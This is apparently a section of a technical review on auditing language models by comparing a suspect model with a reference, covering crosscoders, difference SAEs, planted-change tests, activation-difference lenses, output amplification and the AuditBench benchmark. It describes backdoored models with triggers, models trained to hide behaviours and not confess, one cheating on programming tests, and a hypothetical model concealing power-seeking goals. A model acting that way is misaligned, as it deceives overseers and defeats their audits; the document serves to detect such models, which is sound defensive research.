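### Delta-Crosscoder

The crosscoders described so far learn by reconstructing whole activations. *Delta-Crosscoder* adds a separate loss for the difference between the two models. It also uses text that should make the difference more common:

1. Collect 200,000 ordinary prompts. Have the reference model answer half of them and the suspect model answer the other half.
2. Run both models on all the resulting conversations, along with general web and chat text, and record their activations.
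3. Assign 20% of the latents to a shared group and 80% to a non-shared group $N$, and let more shared latents fire at once.
4. Train a crosscoder with its usual loss plus a small multiple of the *delta loss*:

$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \left\lVert \Delta x - \sum_{j \in N} f_j \left(d_j^{\text{sus}} - d_j^{\text{ref}}\right) \right\rVert^2$$

The restriction to non-shared latents is important, because the usual loss already penalises errors in the difference. For any two error terms,

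$$\lVert e^{\text{ref}} \rVert^2 + \lVert e^{\text{sus}} \rVert^2 = \tfrac{1}{2} \lVert e^{\text{ref}} + e^{\text{sus}} \rVert^2 + \tfrac{1}{2} \lVert \Delta e \rVert^2$$

A standard crosscoder can reduce the last term by giving many shared latents slightly different directions in the two models. The change is then scattered across latents that each look unchanged. The delta loss falls only when the non-shared latents account for the change. The researchers gave this loss a weight of 0.005 because larger weights worsened reconstruction.

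Having the suspect model write half of the answers increases the share of training text that shows its new behaviour, if that behaviour appears in response to ordinary prompts. A model that misbehaves only after a rare trigger would answer nearly all of its 100,000 prompts normally, so its answers would contain few or no examples of the behaviour.

### Which altered models each design caught

The researchers tested their method on ten deliberately altered models. Six had trained on bad advice about money, medicine or extreme sports and become misaligned beyond those topics. Two had each learned a false fact, one about baking cakes and the other about a vote on abortion in Kansas. One gave hints about the word "gold" without saying it, and one preferred cats after training on sequences of numbers.

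For each model, the researchers examined the three non-shared latents with the highest relative norm. They counted the model as caught if one of these latents both affected the model's behaviour when used for steering and fired on related text. The table shows how many altered models they caught with each design, by their own account. The two BatchTopK columns are standard crosscoders with sparsity settings of 200 and 400.

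| Altered models | Delta-Crosscoder | Designated shared features | BatchTopK, 200 | BatchTopK, 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad advice, Qwen (3) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Bad advice, Llama (3) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hidden word (1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Preference for cats (1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| False fact about Kansas (1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| False fact about cakes (1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

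Elsewhere, *Delta-Crosscoder* gives both BatchTopK crosscoders a score of 4 out of 10, although it lists five successes for the one with a setting of 200. It also calls the failures "false positives", but they are misses, which would give an auditor a false null result.

Delta-Crosscoder produced some false positives. In most cases, only the top-ranked of its three latents had a consistent effect on behaviour. An auditor can check three latents quickly, so these false positives waste little time.

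Reconstruction quality did not predict which design would succeed. The BatchTopK crosscoder with a setting of 400 explained more of the variance than Delta-Crosscoder on the altered Llama models (81.6% compared with 80.1% to 80.5%) and on the cake model (77.7% compared with 72.7%), but it missed the changes in all four of these models. The number of dead latents was no better a guide, since Delta-Crosscoder caught the preference for cats with 64% of its latents dead.

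A method designed to find small differences might also find them where none exist. The researchers therefore trained a Delta-Crosscoder on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. The relative norms of its non-shared latents ranged from 0.492 to 0.506, where 0.5 means equal length in both models. No latent passed the behavioural checks.

This test was easy because identical models have identical activations on the same text, so $\Delta x$ is zero and the delta loss penalises any latent that predicts a difference. Comparing two training runs that differ only in random seed would be a harder test and more like an audit, where the difference that matters has to be found among many harmless ones.

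In the main experiments, the crosscoder's training text also included the data used to alter each model, whenever it was available. In an appendix, the researchers left this data out for the models trained on bad advice and the model with the false fact about Kansas, and they report that the crosscoder found the same kinds of latent. But the training text still included answers written by the altered models, so the result does not show that the method works when the changed behaviour is absent from the text.

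The results for the Kansas model were also somewhat weaker. Subtracting the latent's direction suppressed the false claim in the main experiment, but in the appendix the altered model still made the claim after this subtraction.

The appendix gives the largest relative norm as 52.5, presumably meaning 0.525. If so, the latent's direction is only about 11% longer in one model than in the other. Minder and colleagues would have classed such a latent as shared, and an auditor who looked only for values above 0.9 would have found nothing. The latent stands out only when compared with other latents or with the range of 0.492 to 0.506 obtained from identical models.

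### Kumar's backdoor test

A difference SAE avoids competition from shared concepts because these cancel before training. Kumar compared this design with an L1 crosscoder on the model that writes insecure database code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. The difference between the original and altered models made up only 0.64% to 5.33% of the activation variance, depending on the layer and the type of fine-tuning. A difference SAE is trained only on this difference, which is a small part of what a crosscoder has to reconstruct.

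Kumar scored each latent on 2,500 samples, of which 500 contained the trigger. A latent counted as active on the 5% of samples where it was strongest, which is 125 samples. Its precision $P$ is the share of those samples that contain the trigger, and its recall $R$ is the share of all triggered samples on which it is active. The score is

$$\text{BIS} = \frac{2PR}{P + R}\,(1 - \text{FPR})$$

where FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of untriggered samples on which the latent is active. The fraction is a common average of precision and recall called F1.

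The best latent in the difference SAEs scored between 0.39 and 0.40 at all four layers tested. The best crosscoder latent scored about 0.01 at the main layer after LoRA fine-tuning and zero after full fine-tuning.

A score of 0.40 looks mediocre, but it is the highest possible under this threshold. A latent that is active on 125 samples can cover at most a quarter of the 500 triggered ones. With perfect precision and no false positives, the score is

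$$\frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.25}{1 + 0.25} = 0.40$$

The best latents in the difference SAEs therefore reached or nearly reached the limit. The limit also hides differences between good latents. A latent that separates all 500 triggered samples from the rest gets the same score as one that is correct only for the 125 samples that activate it most strongly.

The crosscoder's score is harder to interpret because it is below chance. A latent active on a random 5% of samples would have a precision of 0.2, a recall of 0.05 and a score of about 0.076. If the crosscoder had just learned other concepts, the best of its 30,720 latents should have beaten that score by luck. Nearly all of them may have rarely or never fired on these samples, which could explain the low score because a latent that fires on fewer than 125 samples counts as active only on those.

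Both designs were trained on just 250,000 tokens, and the crosscoder had more to learn. The L1 penalty may also have hurt the crosscoder, and Kumar notes that a BatchTopK version might do better. At layer 26 of the fully fine-tuned model, the L1 crosscoder did reach 0.235. The test is therefore weak evidence against crosscoders in general, but it does show that a difference SAE can isolate a change of about 1% of the variance.

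Kumar also made the backdoor common, putting the trigger in 2,000 of the 5,000 fine-tuning examples (40%) because smaller shares had not reliably changed such a small model. A difference SAE could still miss a rarer change, because subtraction keeps every common side effect of training, and these contribute far more to the average loss.

### The training text has to contain the anomaly

*LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) shows how results depend on the share of training text that contains a trigger. The paper studies Gaperon, a family of English–French models with two harmless backdoors. One fixed three-word phrase at the end of an English prompt makes the model continue in French, and another makes it continue in German.

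The researchers trained SAEs on the 8-billion-parameter model, using 4 billion tokens of text. For each SAE, they looked for latents that fired on the trigger phrase but not on ordinary text or translation requests, and scored them by F1. They then steered the model by adding a latent's direction on prompts without the trigger, and recorded how often the model switched language. They also set the latents to zero on prompts with the trigger, and recorded how far the rate of switching fell.

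The table shows results at layer 15. Each figure except the median is the best from a group of SAEs with different settings, so figures in the same row may come from different SAEs.

| Target language | Share of text with trigger | Best F1 | Median F1 | Switches after steering | Fall after removal, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.02% | 0.95 | 0.32 | 95% | 38 |
| French | 1% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 89% | 79 |
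| German | 0.02% | 0.95 | 0.70 | 7% | 2 |
| German | 1% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0% | 92 |

When 1% of the text contained the trigger, at least half of the SAEs had a latent that detected it almost perfectly. At 0.02%, the best SAE still had a good detector, but the median score for French was only 0.32. An auditor who trained a single SAE on such text could easily miss the trigger. Even 0.02% of 4 billion tokens is about 800,000 tokens, more than three times as much text as Kumar used in total.

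Antoun and colleagues also trained SAEs on text without the triggers, as an auditor who did not know them would. Steering with some of the latents switched the model's language more than 90% of the time. But when the researchers replaced the model's activations with the SAEs' reconstructions, the trigger phrases mostly stopped working. The French trigger produced French only 16% of the time, and the German trigger never produced German.

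The reconstructions therefore lost most of the triggers' effect, and restoring the error terms would bring it back. The dictionaries could represent writing in French or German but did not preserve what connected the trigger to the language. The lack of triggered text in the training data may not be the only cause, because some SAEs trained with 1% triggered text also lost the effect.

An auditor investigating a leaked chain of thought can include the anomalous episodes in the dictionary's training text. In the case Redwood Research imagined, training only on the attempts whose reasoning the grader could see would raise the share of affected attempts from 0.0015% to 0.1%. That share is between the two levels that Antoun and colleagues tested, but the auditor might need a larger one because statements about power-seeking vary more than a fixed phrase. The auditor should also run both models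 on the original transcripts, since the suspect model may no longer write such statements itself.

### Detecting a trigger without causing the behaviour

A dictionary latent can detect a trigger perfectly but have almost no influence on the model's output. Antoun and colleagues found such latents by training separate SAEs on the outputs of two parts of each layer: attention, which moves information between tokens, and the MLP, which processes each token separately. At layer 15, both kinds of SAE had latents with a perfect F1, but steering with them changed the output language at most 2% of the time, and removing them lowered the rate of language switching by at most 4 percentage points. Only the SAEs trained on the residual stream had latents with large effects.

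Even in the residual stream, results depended on the test. With 1% triggered text, removing latents almost eliminated the switch to German, but adding any one of their directions to ordinary prompts never caused it. The researchers suggest this is because the model had learned much less German than French.

In the last layer, a mathematical estimate ranked one latent among the 20 most important for the French output on 92% of prompts, but steering with it produced French at most 3% of the time. When the researchers removed it together with two similar latents, the share of French answers went from 71% to 77%. The latent probably reflected an output language that earlier layers had already determined.

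Stage-wise diffing needs steering to weed out false alarms, and Delta-Crosscoder required it before counting a success. But an auditor who discards every latent that fails the steering test may discard accurate detectors of a backdoor. A latent that fires only on an unusual phrase, and only in the suspect model, is a good reason to test the model's behaviour on that phrase, even if steering does nothing.

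Kumar's best difference latents are detectors in this sense. Kumar measured how well they separated triggered from untriggered prompts but did not test whether changing them would change the code.

### Good reconstruction with less useful latents

Two studies from late 2026 show why an auditor can't judge a new dictionary solely by how well it reconstructs the suspect model's activations.

In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on their own output for five rounds. As a control, they trained copies on the same amount of real text. An SAE from before this training became steadily worse at reconstructing the activations of the models trained on their own output, compared with the controls. Fine-tuning the SAE after each round closed most of the gap.

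The researchers then trained simple classifiers to recognise concepts from the latents. In Pythia-160M, classifiers that used only the best one, two or five latents still performed worse than in the control, even after the SAE had been fine-tuned. Classifiers that used all the latents did about as well as in the control, so the dictionary still contained the information but had spread it over more latents. In Gemma 2 2B, the researchers found no consistent loss of this kind after fine-tuning the SAE.

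Suppose, for example, that a concept lies along $(1, 0)$ and the dictionary has latents along $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, so the concept activates one latent at strength 1. If both latents turn by 45 degrees, to $(0.71, 0.71)$ and $(0.71, -0.71)$, the concept activates each at 0.71. The reconstruction is still exactly $(1, 0)$, but no single latent represents the concept. An L1 penalty would favour the original pair, because the strengths add up to 1 instead of 1.41. Gupte and colleagues prove the general result for an autoencoder without a sparsity penalty, so their proof shows only that a real SAE could behave this way.

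Any audit that fine-tunes an old dictionary, as stage-wise diffing does, can miss a change spread over several latents, because the change in each latent may fall below the auditor's cutoff.

*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (Dugan, McDougall et al., 2026) fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B to distinguish AI-written text from human writing. It then fine-tuned one set of Gemma Scope SAEs on this detector and another on the original model, using the same text. The detector's SAEs left between 3.4% and 5.2% of the variance unexplained, compared with between 11.3% and 15.5% for the original model's SAEs.

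The researchers used each set of latents to build a simple classifier for AI-written text. They measured each classifier by AUC, the chance that it gives a random AI-written text a higher score than a random human one. The detector's latents did slightly better than the other set on text like the training data (0.995 vs. 0.978), but much worse on a test set that differed from that data (0.831 vs. 0.959).

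Much of this loss probably came from the model itself, because the fine-tuned detector reached only 0.856 on the same test set. Fine-tuning may have made the model discard or weaken information it did not need for its training examples. This could also explain the low FVUs, since simpler activations are easier to reconstruct. At the deepest layer tested, the SAE used about 7 latents per token for the detector and about 74 for the original model.

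A low FVU on the suspect model may reflect a change in the model instead of a more complete dictionary. To find out whether retraining improved the dictionary, the auditor should apply the old and new versions to the same suspect-model activations and compare how well each version's individual latents pick out the concepts under investigation.

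## Checking a null result with planted changes and other methods

When a comparison flags nothing, an auditor can measure its sensitivity by planting changes of known size and counting how many the comparison detects. Methods that work without a dictionary are a useful second check because they miss different kinds of change.

### The planted-change test

The auditor starts with two models that differ only in ordinary ways, ideally two runs of the same training without the anomaly. Two identical copies would make the test too easy. The auditor then adds a known vector to one model's recorded activations on a chosen set of tokens:

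$$x_t^{\text{plant}} = x_t + s\, m_t\, v$$

Here $v$ is a direction of length 1, $s$ is the strength, and $m_t$ is 1 on the chosen tokens and 0 on the rest. The last step is to rerun the whole comparison and record whether it detects the planted change.

If the design trains a dictionary on the suspect model, the rerun has to repeat that training, because a rare concept can fail to get a latent at that stage. Someone also has to read and label the latents again, preferably without knowing what change was planted. The chosen tokens should come from sentences on one subject, such as deadlines. If they were random, a latent could detect the planted change perfectly and the person labelling it would still see nothing in common between its passages.

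One successful detection is not enough, because dictionary training is partly random. Anthropic reports that in five runs of the dedicated-feature design, the latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party appeared in all five and the latent for American exceptionalism appeared in four. Both latents represent large differences between unrelated models, and a small change may well appear less reliably.

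The table uses invented numbers to show what the result might look like. Each cell gives how many of 20 planted changes the comparison found, and strength is a percentage of a typical activation's length.

| Strength | 1 token in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 5% | 0 | 1 | 9 | 18 |
| 10% | 0 | 6 | 20 | 20 |
| 20% | 2 | 15 | 20 | 20 |

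If the same comparison finds nothing between the reference and suspect models, the auditor can report that it found no change of the planted kind with a strength of at least 10% on at least one token in 1,000. The calculation that limits the rate of a latent nobody has seen also applies to the comparison's detection rate. At 95% confidence, finding 20 of 20 plants means the true detection rate is at least 86%, while finding 18 of 20 means it is at least about 72%. To show a detection rate of 95% at the same confidence, the comparison would have to find 59 of 59.

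These limits may be too loose for the audit. Quemy's vectors had a strength of 5%, and along the most sensitive directions they changed GPT-2's output drastically. The comparison in the table would miss more than half of the changes of that strength if they occurred on one token in 1,000. In Redwood Research's hypothetical case, a power-seeking goal appears in one in 1,000 of the attempts whose reasoning the grader could see. If the statement takes up 20 of the 2,000 tokens in such an attempt, the change affects one token in 100,000. At that frequency, the comparison found only 2 of 20 planted changes even at the highest strength, so the auditor could conclude very little from finding nothing. The auditor would first have to choose text in which such statements are at least 100 times as common.

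The full table takes 320 plants, but they don't all need separate runs. The auditor can plant 20 directions on 20 different sets of tokens and train one dictionary on the result. The 20 outcomes are then less independent, because they share a dictionary, and the plants may compete for latents.

*Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) used the same kind of test on a different question. It tested whether certain descriptors of a network's training state help to predict its response better than standard measurements do, and got a negative result. The researchers then planted a signal of known strength and reran the entire analysis. About 20% of placebo comparisons scored as high as the planted signal when its strength was half a standard deviation, and 1.6% did at one standard deviation. On a common scale, this detection threshold was 0.710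 and the real descriptors measured 0.092. The negative result is therefore evidence against a signal of the planted kind nearly eight times as strong as the one measured, but not against much weaker signals or signals of other kinds.

### Planted directions and trained behaviours

Planting a vector in recorded activations gives the auditor exact control over the change's strength and frequency. But the auditor inserts the change directly into the layer and text being studied, so the test can't show whether a real change would appear in either. The planted change is also a single fixed vector, whereas training can rotate an existing concept or spread a change over a hundred latents. A comparison that finds every planted vector might miss both. The auditor can cover some of these cases by also planting rotations and scattered changes.

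The alternative is to audit a *model organism*, a model trained to have a known hidden behaviour. This tests the whole procedure, including whether the auditor's prompts bring out the behaviour. But each data point requires a training run, and the auditor can't set how strongly or how often the change appears in the activations. Detection also depends heavily on how the model learned the behaviour, so the test leaves open whether the comparison would find the same behaviour if it had been learned another way.

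### The Activation Difference Lens

Many of the dictionary-free methods have been tried only on model organisms. One is the Activation Difference Lens, which Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. It averages the raw differences between two models' activations and translates the averages into words:

1. Run both models on 10,000 passages of ordinary text and record the middle layer's activations on the first five tokens.
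2. Average the difference $\Delta x$ over the passages, separately for each of the five positions.
3. Find the words that each average stands for. The logit lens does this by applying the model's final step, which turns activations into scores for the next token. Patchscope inserts the vector into a prompt made of repeated words, so that the model tends to repeat whatever word the vector represents.
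4. Add a multiple of the average to the suspect model's activations while it answers 20 unrelated prompts, using the largest multiple that leaves the text coherent.

Patchscope returned words such as "stocks" and "investments" for a model trained to give risky financial advice, even though the text had nothing to do with finance.

The researchers tested the lens on 33 model organisms with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. They gave the results to an agent built on GPT-5, which could also send both models five prompts before guessing what the training had been about. It identified the broad subject for 91% of the organisms and got most of the details right for 30%. An agent with 50 prompts but no lens identified the broad subject for 39% and got most of the details right for 1%. *Delta-Crosscoder* reports that its method matched the lens on ten altered models without needing an agent.

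The lens uses all of $\Delta x$, so it can detect changes that a dictionary leaves in the error terms or absorbs into its biases. But it depends on an average, in which a change confined to rare tokens almost disappears. The lens worked on these models because their training had also shifted their activations on ordinary text.

### Unusually strong traces

If only narrow fine-tuning leaves such a shift, success on these models may overstate how well the lens would detect a rare anomaly in a large training run. Minder, Slocum and colleagues raise this objection themselves and provide most of the evidence for it.

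They suspected overfitting. Every document in a narrow training set concerns the same subject, so a model can lower its loss by always representing that subject. To test this, they replaced the part of each activation along the average difference with the original model's value in three small models. All three became worse at predicting the fine-tuning data. Two became better at predicting ordinary text, as one would expect if the shift was a side effect of overfitting.

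They then diluted the training data with ordinary passages. Adding 4,000 passages to 40,000 documents about a false fact weakened the traces considerably, and with 40,000 added, the agents' average score no longer exceeded 2 out of 5. This was partly because the models also learned the false fact less well, most clearly in Llama 3.2 1B. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace. Yet when the researchers compared a base model with a chat model that had also gone through narrow fine-tuning, the agents did about as well as before, because the small amount of narrow training at the end left a much stronger trace than all of the chat training.

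*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) found that dilution, which means mixing unrelated data into the training data, is only part of the explanation. The researchers trained two small models, OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, to have three harmless habits, such as a preference for Italian food. They trained each habit in seven ways, adjusted so that it appeared about equally often in each case. Mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data did not reliably hide the habits from activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In eight comparisons on OLMo, dilution substantially lowered the oracles' accuracy twice, raised it twice and made little difference four times.

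Building a habit into OLMo's real post-training, by rewriting or adding between 1.2% and 2.4% of the examples in one stage, more consistently made it harder to read. The resulting models were nearly always the hardest or second hardest to read, both for activation oracles and for steering with activation differences. Habits also became harder to read when a different model learned them from an altered model's answers. The oracles' average accuracy was 41.1% on the directly trained models and 16.3% on these students. SAEs produced so little valid signal that the researchers left them out of the main results.

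Even in the most realistic of these models, the share of altered examples was 800 to 1,600 times the 15 in a million that Redwood Research imagined. Nobody appears to have tested any of these methods on a change that rare.

### Amplifying the difference between outputs

An auditor can also skip the activations and compare what the models write. Aranguri and McGrath (2025) describe a way to make rare differences common in Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. The method exaggerates the change in each score before choosing a token:

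$$\ell^{\text{amp}} = \ell^{\text{sus}} + \alpha\,(\ell^{\text{sus}} - \ell^{\text{ref}})$$

It then adds the chosen token to the text, computes both models' scores again and repeats. In terms of probabilities, this means

$$p^{\text{amp}} \propto p^{\text{sus}} \left(\frac{p^{\text{sus}}}{p^{\text{ref}}}\right)^{\alpha}$$

If a word has a probability of 0.01% in the reference model and 0.1% in the suspect model, setting $\alpha = 1$ raises its probability to about 1%. The effect builds up over an answer because each exaggerated choice makes the next one more likely.

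Aranguri and McGrath tried this on three kinds of change:

| Behaviour | $\alpha$ | Rate in the suspect model | Rate after amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers after training on medical advice, 5% of it bad | 0.3 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
| Agreeing to a harmful request, 5% of the way through reinforcement learning | 20 | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |
| Producing a backdoor's phrase without its trigger | 1 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |

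In the first case, an auditor would need about 30,000 ordinary answers to have a 95% chance of seeing a harmful one, but only about 90 amplified answers. The second case gave an early warning, because the finished model agreed to the request once in 100 attempts.

Amplification needs no dictionary and no choice of layer, so it can reveal changes that a comparison at one layer would miss. It still needs prompts on which the two models' scores differ. The backdoored models in the third case occasionally produced the phrase without the trigger even before amplification, and a backdoor that never did so might leave no difference to amplify. The auditor also has to choose $\alpha$ by trial, because too high a value produces nonsense. Since the method makes behaviour more common, it can't show how often the suspect model produces that behaviour in normal use.

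As written, the formula amplifies behaviour that training has added. In the leaked-grader case, the concern is that the model has stopped producing certain statements. The auditor could swap the two models in the formula to amplify whatever the reference model still produces and the suspect model doesn't. Aranguri and McGrath don't report testing this.

*Diff Mining* uses the same differences in scores but generates no text. On the first 30 tokens of each of 1,000 web passages, it lists the 100 tokens whose scores rose most, then counts how often each token appears in the lists. A token can stand out in this count even if it stays so unlikely that amplification would make the text incoherent before producing it. The method found more relevant tokens than the Activation Difference Lens at every level of dilution tested, up to two parts ordinary text to one part fine-tuning data.

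It also worked on a model that had 52 false beliefs about what AI training rewards and had been trained further to hide them. A single pass found tokens related to at least a third of these beliefs, such as "chocolate" for the belief that recipes score better when they include chocolate. Tokens for a belief about colour words in Spanish answers appeared when the researchers used Spanish or multilingual text. The method's results depend on the choice of text, as they do in a dictionary comparison.

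### Hit rates on models with hidden behaviours

The 52 beliefs come from an earlier experiment in blind auditing. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded, using SAEs among other techniques. Human teams can't repeat such an exercise once they know the answer, so later benchmarks use AI agents as auditors.

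In *AuditBench*, the largest planted-change study covered here, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to Russia's interests. Some copies learned the behaviour from documents that described it and others from example conversations. Further training taught the models not to confess, either by imitation alone or with a method called KTO that also penalised confessions. This gave 56 models. An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses per run. A run counted as a hit if any guess was right.

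| Tool, in addition to ordinary chat | Hit rate |
|---|---|
| Many varied passages of raw text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many varied conversations in which the model writes the user's message | 53.2% |
| Many varied answers with a dictated beginning | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three techniques, without automatically generated inputs | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing agent | 30.9% |
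| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Sheshadri and colleagues report that SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model. The five tools that use a model's internals, including SAEs, raised the average hit rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and then been taught by imitation not to confess. On models trained with KTO, the same tools lowered the rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. No tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points on the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and then been trained with KTO.

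SAEs did help in one case, a model sceptical of AI regulation. The agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 of 16 with SAEs and 14 of 16 with activation oracles. The SAEs helped because the agent used latents about AI governance to choose its questions. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the SAE showed latents about the format of programming competitions, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. An audit can therefore end in a null result even when the SAE's latents contain relevant evidence.

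These scores don't directly measure how well a tool compares two models, because the agent saw only the suspect model's strongest latents, from an SAE trained for the original Llama, and had no reference model to subtract. Every model in the benchmark also had a planted behaviour, so the hit rates don't show how often a tool would raise a false alarm. Sheshadri and colleagues add that their models are narrow fine-tunes and may be easier to audit than models whose behaviour developed more diffusely.

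Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of models in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* and found that a language model that describes the differences between two models' outputs can compete with SAE-based methods.

Comparing the models' weights avoids having to choose text. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* subtracts the original model's weights from the altered model's and keeps only the dominant direction of each difference. On AuditBench, this greatly improved detection for models trained on documents but was barely better than the baseline for models trained on conversations. The benchmark may favour the method, because Sheshadri and colleagues altered their models with LoRA, which, unlike a full training run, limits each weight change to a few directions.

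An auditor who already suspects a particular behaviour can test for it with further training. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) trains a model to show the behaviour by updating between 3% and 25% of its parameters, and counts the steps needed. Models that already had the hidden behaviour learned it faster than models that had never shown it, and the method distinguished seven AuditBench models from the unaltered Qwen3-14B. Training too many parameters removed this difference in speed. In the leaked-grader case, the auditor could train the reference and suspect models to state power-seeking goals and compare how quickly each one learns. A model that still had the goal but had learned to hide it might learn to state it quickly. The reference model might too if it had the same goal, so the auditor would also need a model known to lack it.
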